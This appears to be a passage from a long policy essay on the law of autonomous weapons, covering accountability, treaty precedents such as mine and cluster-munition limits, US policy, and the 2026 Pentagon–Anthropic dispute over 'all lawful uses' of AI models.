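*Warfare* gives the case against worrying too much, which is that a human still decided to use the weapon and may deserve blame more than the tool does. It also concedes that blaming that person for a machine's unpredictable act may seem unfair. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that the delay between authorisation and attack lets a commander deny knowing what the system did.

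States have agreed that responsibility cannot pass to machines, but this does not settle whether to blame the engineer who wrote the target profile or the commander who activated the weapon. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomes the principle but maintains that accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control. Panama told the expert group in September that human control is necessary to determine who would be legally responsible for a war crime.

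The law on state responsibility is clearer. Under articles that the International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state answers for the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* argues that this rule, in Article 4, fits autonomous weapons better than Article 8, which covers people acting under a state's instructions or control. If a military command fields the weapon, the state answers for the strike regardless of who or what carried it out.

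But a state is responsible only if it has also broken a rule. States seem to agree that an accident that happens despite due care breaks no rule, so the families of the bus passengers might have no claim. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts" to fill this gap. Under her proposal, states would pay for the harm their autonomous weapons cause even when no individual is guilty. This would give governments a financial reason to demand safer weapons, though it would not give engineers rules for programming them.

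Machines could provide better evidence than soldiers do. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. A weapon can record its inputs and strikes automatically, although delegates deleted the traceability requirement. Even complete records may not help the public, because a state can keep them without disclosing anything to its own citizens.

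### Where human rights law begins

The law of war allows soldiers to shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep, but human rights law permits the state to use lethal force only as a last resort, which in practice means warning or arresting people whenever possible. Human rights law still applies in wartime, as the International Court of Justice held in 1996, though governments disagree about how far it constrains soldiers in battle or abroad.

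The legal standard for a shot may depend on facts that no sensor can detect. A man walking towards a border post with a rifle would look the same to an autonomous gun whether he was a rebel or a smuggler. Soldiers may shoot him on sight if he is fighting for a rebel army at war with the state, but they must try to stop him without killing him if he is a smuggler. Lawyers would also ask whether the rebels are organised enough, and the fighting intense enough, for an armed conflict to exist at all.

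At the September session, delegates disagreed over whether the elements should refer to law beyond international humanitarian law (IHL). Israel wanted the paragraph on use to mention only IHL, because broader wording could bring in obligations from other fields. Bangladesh preferred "international law, in particular IHL", because the lawfulness of using these weapons does not depend on IHL alone. Human Rights Watch read the wider phrase as including human rights law.

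The United States suggested the phrase "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict". Israel was willing to consider it, while Norway thought it would still cover human rights law wherever that law applies in war. According to another United Nations transcript, the Chair used almost the same words to describe the requirement of control and judgement when he presented the adopted report. Israel and Norway could therefore both accept the phrase without agreeing about the case of the man at the border.

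A human rights court would also examine how people had programmed the gun. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a case in which British soldiers in Gibraltar had killed three IRA members, wrongly believing that the three could detonate a bomb at any moment. The judges accepted that the soldiers' belief was honest, but they found a violation of the right to life by ten votes to nine, partly because the planners had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

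An instruction to fire at anyone who matches a target profile would be very hard to defend as a last resort. The ICRC concludes that using anti-personnel autonomous weapons for policing would probably be incompatible with human rights law. In the safest design, a person classifies the situation and switches the weapon off wherever human rights law may govern.

### Is silence permission?

In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, and France objected that no rule gave Turkey that power. The Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey in 1927, holding that restrictions on the independence of states "cannot be presumed". Lawyers usually summarize this as the principle that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit.

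Under the *Lotus* principle, a state may let its robots fire to protect themselves or its boats return fire automatically, as long as each strike complies with existing law. The principle suits governments that want proof before they accept new limits. But Judge Bruno Simma of the International Court of Justice argued in 2010 that international law may leave an act neither prohibited nor permitted. The principle also gives a designer little help, because a robot that fires to save itself and one that never does would both be lawful, and the designer would still have to choose between them.

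The Martens Clause is the usual answer to gaps in the treaties. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat, proposed it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, after delegates failed to agree on the status of civilians who resist an occupying army. Its modern form, in Additional Protocol I, provides that people in cases the treaties do not cover remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The preamble to the CCW contains a similar passage. Pakistan mentioned the Clause in September when it argued that autonomous weapons raise questions beyond those the rules on targeting cover.

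On the weak reading, the Clause only restates that customary law applies where treaties don't cover a case. Britain argued in the 1996 nuclear weapons case that anyone who calls a weapon unlawful must identify a customary rule against it. No customary rule covers a robot's self-defence or the behaviour of two countries' uncrewed boats, so on this reading the Clause gives the designer no new rule.

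On the strong reading, humanity and public conscience can themselves make conduct unlawful. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen defended a version of this view in his dissent in the same case, and Human Rights Watch relied on the Clause in 2018 to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. A designer could derive from the strong reading an instruction to use no target profile that represents people.

It is hard to know what public conscience requires. In an Ipsos survey published in 2021, 62% of people across 28 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans' opposition depended on the circumstances, and weakened when the weapons would protect their own troops. Even a near-unanimous public could hardly settle how many seconds a robot should wait before firing at a car. The International Court of Justice praised the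 Martens Clause as an effective response to rapidly changing military technology, but did not use it to ban nuclear weapons in every circumstance.

In 2000, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal denied that humanity and public conscience are independent sources of law, but thought they could guide the interpretation of imprecise rules. Designers faced with a vague rule could therefore choose the more humane reading, though this does not help them where there is no rule to interpret.

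### Fire or hold?

A soldier who knows of no relevant rule can stop and think, or ask an officer. Software has to do something in every case, even if its programmers never deliberately chose what. One possible default is to strike unless forbidden, which resembles the *Lotus* principle. The other is to hold fire unless the strike is clearly permitted, which is closer to the spirit of the Martens Clause.

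Suppose a weapon encounters 100 objects that match its target profile. Striking 60 of them would clearly be lawful, striking 25 would clearly be unlawful, and the law leaves the other 15 open. With perfect information, a weapon that strikes unless the law clearly prohibits it would strike 75 objects, and one that strikes only when the law clearly permits it would strike 60. Now suppose mud or smoke hides some of the signs these weapons need. If the first weapon misses the prohibition in five of the 25 unlawful cases, it makes five unlawful strikes. If the second cannot confirm six of the 60 lawful targets, it does not strike those six. The second weapon may still mistake an ambulance for a tank, but it will not strike merely because it failed to see a red cross.

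Because international humanitarian law seldom requires an attack, a weapon that holds fire will rarely cause its user to break the law. This gives designers a reason to make holding fire the default. That caution may endanger the user's own side, as when a ship's gun lets a missile through, but designers can reduce the risk by defining narrow cases in advance. If a navy's lawyers agree that the gun may always fire at an object approaching at a missile's speed in an area closed to civilian aircraft, the gun can fire at once whichever default it has. The default still matters when a slower aircraft does not answer the radio.

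Asking an operator is better when there is time and a working radio link, but the weapon still needs an instruction in case nobody answers. If that instruction is to hold fire, the designer must also choose before launch how the flight will end. After two hours, a loitering weapon that has struck nothing is still in the air with a live warhead and little fuel. It may be able to fly back, disarm itself and crash, or explode in the air, and each option could endanger the people below.

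## Have treaties ever told a weapon how to behave?

In 1907, governments meeting at The Hague agreed how soon a drifting sea mine must become harmless. They did this because mines left adrift by the Russo-Japanese war of 1904–05 had kept sinking merchant ships and fishing boats after the fighting ended.

### One hour at sea

Hague Convention VIII, in the text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, sets rules for contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. It forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. The convention also requires torpedoes to become harmless once they have missed.

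These duties fall on states, but they describe what the weapon must do, and nobody has to judge a target to comply with them. A builder could meet the one-hour rule with a plug that dissolves in seawater, so that the mine floods and sinks. An inspector could test this by putting a mine in the water and waiting an hour. The text doesn't specify exactly when control ends, but a cautious builder would count the hour from when the mine leaves the ship.

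Other parts of the Convention are much vaguer. Navies must "do their utmost" to make anchored mines harmless "within a limited time", but the limit is not specified. They may not mine an enemy's coast "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping", which a navy can get around by stating a second purpose. France and Germany refused to accept even that rule. In the preamble, the states admitted that they could not yet forbid contact mines altogether, so the specifications were partly a substitute for a ban.

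The Convention applies only if every country in a war has joined it. Russia had not, so the Convention did not formally apply in the First World War. According to the study *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it has never strictly applied in any war. It also covers only contact mines, not modern "influence" mines, which react to a ship's magnetism, noise or pressure. But the study concludes that the Convention influenced customary law. Like the Convention, the San Remo Manual of 1994, a restatement of the law of naval warfare by experts, requires free-floating mines to become harmless within an hour after their user loses control of them.

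### Thirty days on land

The parties to the CCW set more demanding figures for landmines in *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II. Its strictest figures apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10% of these mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

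An engineer can design a mine to meet these figures. If self-destruction fails in 10% of mines and the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up can fail in at most 1% of cases to meet the limit of one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). If self-destruction fails in only 2% of mines, the back-up can fail in up to 5% of cases. To be 95% confident that the design meets the limit, a laboratory would have to test about 3,000 mines and find none still working after 120 days. The Protocol does not prescribe any such test.

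Hand-laid mines must meet the same figures unless soldiers mark, fence and watch the area, and clear it before they abandon it. An army can therefore build the limit into the mine or rely on people to enforce it. The Protocol also requires every anti-personnel mine to give a mine detector at least as strong a signal as eight grams of iron.

The same document repeats the proportionality rule of Additional Protocol I almost word for word, again without a number. Its negotiators agreed on a limit of one working mine in a thousand, but they did not try to define "excessive".

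They also set no failure rates for anti-vehicle mines. Scattered mines of this kind need only have, "to the extent feasible", a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up that stops them working once they no longer serve their military purpose. States later tried to tighten these rules, but the talks failed in 2006. A negotiating text kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists detectability and "active life", meaning how long a mine stays dangerous, as the most controversial issues. The failure is a discouraging precedent for the loitering weapon, which also targets vehicles.

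More than a hundred states have joined Amended Protocol II, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Some had to change little to meet the figures, since American scattered mines already destroyed themselves within about two weeks. Others could delay making older mines comply for up to nine years after the Protocol entered into force. China and Pakistan did so, and Belarus invoked the same clause when it joined in 2004, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. The Protocol provides for annual reports and consultations but not inspections, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a country's mines meet the figures.

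### A specification for sensor-guided weapons

The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans cluster munitions, but it exempts a munition that has all five of these features:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, the small bombs that it scatters
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
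- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature

The exemption covers artillery shells such as the German SMArt 155, which releases two submunitions that scan the ground for armoured vehicles as they fall. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions like these as autonomous weapons, so states have already written a technical specification for one kind of autonomous weapon. The American CBU-105 bomb also uses sensors to find vehicles, but it is not exempt because it carries ten canisters of four small warheads each.

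Governments can copy a treaty's numerical limits into their own law without interpreting them. Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (Justice Canada, 2014) repeats the treaty limits of ten submunitions and four kilograms. A Canadian inspector and a German one should therefore reach the same answer about the same shell, but they might not if the treaty exempted munitions that were "sufficiently precise".

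But the exemption does not set a standard for how well the sensor must recognise its target, or require the "single target object" to be military. A submunition that reliably found and struck buses could have all five features, and only the ordinary rules on distinction would forbid using it that way.

The exemption also sets no maximum failure rate, unlike Amended Protocol II. Experience in Lebanon had made campaigners distrust such rates, because tests could understate how often weapons failed in combat. Israel's M85 submunition had a self-destruction mechanism, and its makers' tests suggested that fewer than 1% would fail to explode. A 2007 study published by Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and other unexploded weapons, estimated that about 10% failed in the 2006 war.

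In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reports new threats of cluster munition procurement and proliferation since then.

### Banning a whole class

A ban leaves even less for combatants to decide, because a commander who doesn't have the weapon never has to judge whether using it would be lawful. In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Their protocol even sets a numerical threshold, treating eyesight worse than 20/200 as seriously disabling. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet from a sign to read what most people can read from 200 feet.

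The ICRC considers bans especially effective when they come before armies use a weapon widely. It cites the blinding-laser protocol and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states gave up explosive bullets weighing less than 400 grams. The laser ban has held well. The United States, Russia and China have all joined it, and there has been no confirmed case of an army using such a weapon in battle since. States also lost little by joining, because armies could keep the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs, and few of them needed a weapon whose main purpose was to blind soldiers.

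Anti-personnel mines were much harder to give up, because armies had relied on them for decades. The 1997 Ottawa Treaty obliges its members "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer them. It covers mines designed to explode when a person is present, close by or touching them. In effect, this outlaws a target profile. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would do the same.

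Treaty drafters still had to define anti-personnel mines carefully. Amended Protocol II defines them as mines "primarily" designed to be set off by a person. Austria declared that the word was meant to exclude anti-vehicle mines with devices that prevent tampering, but a manufacturer could also use it to argue that a mine dangerous to people had another main purpose. The 1997 treaty dropped "primarily" and exempted those anti-vehicle mines separately.

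### Leaving the mine ban

For about 25 years the treaty worked well among its members. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but the major states outside the treaty also largely avoided using the mines for years.

The war in Ukraine has weakened the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five gave Russia's invasion as the reason. Lebanon has since joined, bringing membership to 162, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a British mine-clearance charity.

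Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the treaty a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the conflict ends. It declared the treaty suspended instead, which Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) calls unlawful. A rule gives limited protection if it holds only until an army badly wants the weapon, and a ban on some autonomous weapons could come under the same pressure.

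Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the rise partly to new use, production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines. Myanmar, which is outside the treaty, had 1,891 of the casualties, according to the Associated Press's *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). These figures show that the ban does little to restrain those who never accepted it, but they are poor evidence of how its members behave.

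The five countries that left the Ottawa Convention had to withdraw openly before they could lay mines, because "never under any circumstances" cannot be read to allow it. A government that finds a duty to take "feasible" precautions inconvenient can stay in the treaty and interpret "feasible" more loosely. The five are also still bound by Amended Protocol II. If Poland scatters anti-personnel mines along its border, the protocol allows at most one in a thousand to still work after 120 days.

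### What states were willing to measure

| Treaty | What states agreed | Did the United States, Russia and China join? |
|---|---|---|
| Sea mines, 1907 | One hour until a drifting mine is harmless | The United States and China did; Russia did not |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Ban on a class | All three did |
| Landmines, 1996 | Failure rates at 30 and 120 days | All three did |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Ban on a class | None did |
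| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Ban, with an exemption based partly on number and weight | None did |

All five treaties concern properties that people can check before a war begins. A mine's timer, for example, runs for the same time no matter who lays the mine or what the enemy is doing. Proportionality, however, depends on the value of a particular target on a particular day, and the attacker may be the only one who knows that value. None of these treaties supplies a formula for proportionality.

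States have set numerical limits that no principle dictates. No principle of IHL requires 30 days rather than 20, or explains why a submunition must weigh more than four kilograms. Negotiators bargained over these figures because a rough limit was more useful than none.

Some of the figures imply a judgement about how much risk to civilians is acceptable. If an army scatters 100,000 mines that just meet the limit in Amended Protocol II, about 100 will still work after four months, and some may kill farmers or children. States accepted that risk without specifying a number of deaths. They may therefore be willing to limit how often a machine malfunctions, even though they have never agreed how many civilian deaths a target can justify.

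The treaties that the major powers have joined also suggest what they will accept. All three joined the treaties on blinding lasers and on landmine failure rates, which required few changes or gave them time to adapt. They stayed out of treaties that would have made them give up weapons they still wanted. For autonomous weapons, a limit on the length of a search may therefore be easier to agree on than a ban on targeting people. But a limit that is easy to build into a weapon can still fail politically, as the cap on engagements did when delegates deleted it in September 2026.

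### Are mines too simple a model?

A sceptic can object that a mine's behaviour depends on a few parts that stay the same until it explodes or decays, whereas an autonomous weapon may run software that its makers can change overnight. An autonomous weapon's performance also depends on where it is used. The truck detector described earlier was reliable on one road but mostly wrong in an area full of civilian trucks. A treaty that allowed "1% wrong strikes" would also have to specify the traffic, weather and deception in the test.

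The objection is convincing about recognising targets, and the cluster munitions treaty supports it. Even for weapons whose submunitions had to pick out a single object, the treaty specified the number and weight of the submunitions but set no standard for the sensor's accuracy.

It is a much weaker argument against limits on time, area or the number of strikes, because the adaptive software does not have to enforce them. In Amended Protocol II, the back-up in a scattered mine works when a part such as a battery runs out irreversibly, so it does not rely on the main mechanism. The designer of a loitering weapon could similarly add a separate circuit, which the targeting software cannot alter, to disarm the warhead after two hours. An inspector could test that circuit without understanding how the weapon recognises a tank.

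The 1907 rules applied only to contact mines, so they did not cover mines with newer triggers. A time limit for weapons that use neural networks could become outdated in the same way, but a limit on how long any weapon may search without supervision would still apply if the technology changed.

It is harder to write specifications for weapons that keep learning after activation. States could ban them as a class, as they did with blinding lasers, without having to measure each one. But they would still have to define the class, and a ban on any weapon that "changes its functioning" might also cover a ship's gun that corrects its aim for the wind.

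## Who chooses when more than one reading is lawful?

Treaties limit how long a scattered mine may stay dangerous, but none specifies how likely it must be that a truck is military before a weapon may attack it. Where the law allows more than one answer, each government chooses its own, and its officers and engineers turn that choice into orders and weapon settings.

### From treaty to setting

States choose between lawful readings in stages. Government lawyers write a manual that sets out how their country reads the law. Ministers or senior officials issue policy directives, which can add limits for political or practical reasons. Commanders then receive rules of engagement, which combine law, policy and the aims of a particular operation. These rules may be stricter than the law but cannot permit anything it forbids. An autonomous weapon adds another stage, in which somebody enters the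 settings for the mission.

| Stage | Who decides | What it might settle for the loitering weapon | Usually public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National manual | Government lawyers | Whether an oil depot can be a target because of its export revenue | Yes |
| Policy directive | Ministers or senior officials | Who must approve the weapon before the army buys and uses it | Often |
| Rules of engagement | Senior commanders, with political approval | Whether commanders may use it near a town | Rarely |
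| Mission settings | The commander and the weapon's crew | Target profile, match threshold, area and time limit | No |

The later stages can change a great deal while the law stays the same. Air defence crews, for example, receive one of three standing orders. Under "weapons free" they may fire at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight" they may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Suppose a crew tracks ten aircraft and has identified five as friendly and three as hostile. It may fire at five of them under "weapons free" but only three under "weapons tight". An engineer could build all three orders into an automatic gun, but a commander would still have to choose one.

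Words can also change their meaning between stages. One question in *ARMOR 2025*, an exam for AI models based on American military documents, is about what proportionality requires under the rules of engagement. The correct answer is that force used in self-defence may be more intense than the hostile act, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what the response requires. This answer does not mention civilians, but the treaty rule of the same name is about harm to them. An engineer who used the definition of one rule to program the other would build the wrong test.

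### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It applies to every stage from design to use, and to guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons. Its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require anyone to control the weapon by hand or approve each strike, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains. A commander who studied the ten-kilometre square and then launched the loitering weapon could meet the requirement without supervising the weapon.

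The directive is much clearer about procedure, including who decides what is "appropriate", than about what that word means. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons, although the deputy defence secretary can waive their review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand.

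Britain's 2022 policy uses similar wording, treating weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" as unacceptable. The policy accepts that people can be involved by setting a weapon's limits beforehand, so its demand for human involvement may be no stricter than the American directive's demand for a design that allows for human judgement. Either government could approve or reject the loitering weapon under its own policy.

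The American directive may also be changing. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. It is unclear from public reports whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. If it did not, the 2023 version still applies.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in a letter that a rushed update could weaken testing and lead to more deaths among civilians and friendly troops. The memorandum's stated aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Hegseth must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days and explain it, but Congress does not have to approve it.

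A Senate committee wants to put more of the policy into law. Its draft defence bill of June 2026 keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but also lists features a weapon must have, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). These include a way for people to stop the weapon, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The last item resembles the traceability requirement that delegates deleted in Geneva three months later. Congress can adopt such a rule without waiting for 127 other countries, but the bill is not yet law and would bind only American forces.

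### What changes when a reading becomes code

When an officer applies a vague rule, the next officer may apply it differently. Software applies the same reading every time.

Suppose 100 officers each find a truck that is 70% likely to be military, and half of them think this is certain enough to attack. They strike 50 trucks, of which about 15 are civilian. If the army instead uses 100 autonomous weapons with a confidence threshold of 65%, the weapons strike all 100 trucks, including about 30 civilian ones. If the threshold is 75%, they strike none, and about 70 military trucks escape. Lawyers could defend either threshold under the doubt rule, so one official's choice of threshold decides whether the weapons strike about 30 civilian trucks or none.

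People in the field also lose some discretion. An officer may know that the bakers in a certain town drive old army lorries, but that knowledge is no use if the weapon has no setting for it. Designers could let commanders raise the threshold for attack above the level headquarters sets, but never lower it.

Armies have a good reason to keep thresholds secret, because an enemy who knew them could disguise trucks to fall just below them. But other governments cannot protest a reading they have never seen, and parliaments cannot correct it. Rules of engagement are usually secret too, but many soldiers have to read them and some may object, whereas only a few engineers may ever see a threshold in a configuration file.

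The effect grows if one program directs many weapons. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat software that assigns targets to drones as an autonomous weapon in its own right, even if the drones are simple. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also calls for updated definitions. The directive's tests would then clearly cover this software, where a disputed reading could do the most damage.

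The Pentagon is also organising an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single command could make settings more consistent across the armed forces, which would help only if the settings were good, because bad ones would cause harm more widely.

But putting a reading into software has advantages. Somebody has to choose the threshold before the battle, when lawyers have time to argue about it. Testers can run the software on thousands of simulated roads, count the civilian trucks it strikes at each threshold, and show ministers the results. Nobody can test an officer's judgement so thoroughly. After a bad strike, investigators can replay the recorded data, and engineers can change the threshold on every weapon the same day, which is much faster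 than retraining thousands of soldiers.

These advantages are greatest when the legal reading is an explicit setting. In a trained AI model, it may be spread across billions of numbers that nobody can translate into a rule. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, cannot patch a deployed version like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before use, according to the facts set out by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Fast correction also carries a risk, because a government under pressure can loosen every weapon's threshold as quickly as it can tighten it.

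### When allies read the law differently

NATO countries have long fought together under different readings of the law. The alliance agrees on common rules of engagement, and each member can add its own restrictions, known as caveats. A pilot can decline a mission that a caveat rules out, but engineers have to build each caveat into shared software as a setting.

Suppose an ally buys an American loitering weapon whose list of targets includes oil depots that matter only for export revenue. If the ally rejects the American view that such "war-sustaining" targets are lawful, it has to remove the depots from the list. That is easy if the list is a file it can edit, but much harder if the maker has trained the American view into a model or refuses to reveal how the weapon chooses its targets. The ally would then have to test the weapon to find out which targets it accepts that the ally considers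 unlawful.

Allies could agree on one setting that satisfies all of them, but their weapons could then attack fewer targets. If five allies each rule out a different 5% of possible targets, the common setting allows only 75%. Separate national settings avoid this loss, but the allies must keep track of whose settings are in each weapon.

Another difficulty arises when one country's software finds a target and another country's weapon strikes it. If the first system sends only the label "military objective", the second army acts on a legal conclusion it did not reach and might reject. Sending the evidence, such as a vehicle's shape, position and recent movements, would let each army apply its own reading of the law, but it takes more time and requires a better radio link.

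NATO members agreed in 2021 that their military AI should be lawful, traceable and reliable, among other principles, but they set no thresholds. Allies may lack even basic information about each other's weapons. Gallego asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons stationed in their territory or passing through it, and warned that American forces could lose access to foreign bases and airspace after an accident.

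### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether a supplier may set its own limits on military use. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, these limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

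In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term that allowed Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

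Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He accepted that the government makes military decisions. He also wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but considered current AI too unreliable to run them. The company argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Hegseth replied that the company wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, objected in a memo to terms that would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law". He later said Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington appeal, argued that a company embedded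 in military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
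| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law on sabotage by an "adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | The government punished the company for its criticism, without evidence that it would sabotage its model | The law covers anyone who can manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive |
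| Position in late November 2026 | Designation set aside | Designation in force; request for a rehearing pending |

The California court accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish Anthropic so broadly. The Washington judges held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

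On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

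Both cases concerned the government's power over suppliers, and neither court decided whether an AI model may lawfully control an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude or any similar model in such a weapon.

### Is "lawful" enough?

In practice, the term "all lawful uses" allows whatever the Pentagon sincerely believes to be lawful. The Pentagon's lawyers write the manual that interprets the law of war, its commanders issue the rules of engagement, and American courts seldom review the result. In 2010, for example, the full D.C. Circuit dismissed a suit over an American missile strike on a Sudanese medicine factory because the judges considered the choice of target a matter for the president and Congress. The term still rules out an attack on a refugee camp with no military target in it, but it rules out very little in cases where competent lawyers disagree.

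Anthropic's two exclusions reveal different weaknesses in the Pentagon's term. The exclusion on autonomous warfare rested on reliability, which already matters legally because users must be able to judge that a weapon's strikes will be lawful. If Amodei was right about current models, many uses of them in autonomous weapons would be unlawful, and the Pentagon's term would already exclude them. But the Pentagon would decide whether the model was reliable enough. The exclusion on surveillance rested on a gap in the law, and a promise to act lawfully doesn't rule out surveillance that the law fails to prohibit.

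The Pentagon has a strong argument that the government, not its suppliers, should choose. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. If every supplier set its own limits, a commander might have to follow several sets of terms in one operation, and the next supplier's limits might be foolish. This argument justifies buying from another supplier, which Hegseth said the Pentagon could easily do, but not barring military contractors from all business with the company.

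A supplier still influences how its model behaves even if its contract terms are removed. The appeals court noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. A company that accepts "all lawful uses" still trains its model, and that training may influence which vehicles the model treats as military or how cautiously it handles uncertain cases. The Pentagon could therefore have rejected a written limit while accepting others that it would have to discover by testing.

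"Lawful" is therefore too weak a norm for behaviour when only the user decides what it means. Giving the supplier the final word would be a poor remedy, since a company answers to its owners and knows less about the battlefield. The norm would be stronger if someone outside the chain of command could examine the user's reading and object to it.

### Narrowing the choice

Governments could start by publishing how they read the law. About thirty have published papers on how international law applies to cyber operations. Similar papers on autonomous weapons could explain when an attack begins, whether a class of vehicles can be a specific military objective, and when a person must be able to stop a strike. A government could publish all this without revealing any of the thresholds its weapons use. Publication does not make governments agree, but it lets others see when a government changes its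 reading. Other countries and scholars could criticise the presumption of civilian status that the Pentagon added to its law of war manual in 2023 because the manual is public.

Legislatures can see more than the public. American law requires the Pentagon to report to Congress every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The Senate committee's draft would add a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The record would help most if it included the weapon's settings during each incident, because an accident may come from a reading of the law that worked as its authors intended.

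Allies could also work through the scenarios by Persi Paoli and colleagues before they share a weapon, and each government could use them to test its own rules of engagement. If two allies give different answers about the convoy at the bridge, they can add a national setting before either deploys the weapon. The exercise is cheap, and it may especially help countries that cannot afford their own simulations. But governments may hesitate to reveal their answers on the hardest cases, even though those are the answers their allies most need.

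Blycha and colleagues suggest a more technical approach, loading the law into the machine. This would work well for a new statute or a changed order. But the treaties on targeting seldom change, and the disputes are about what they mean, so an army would have to load its own interpretation.

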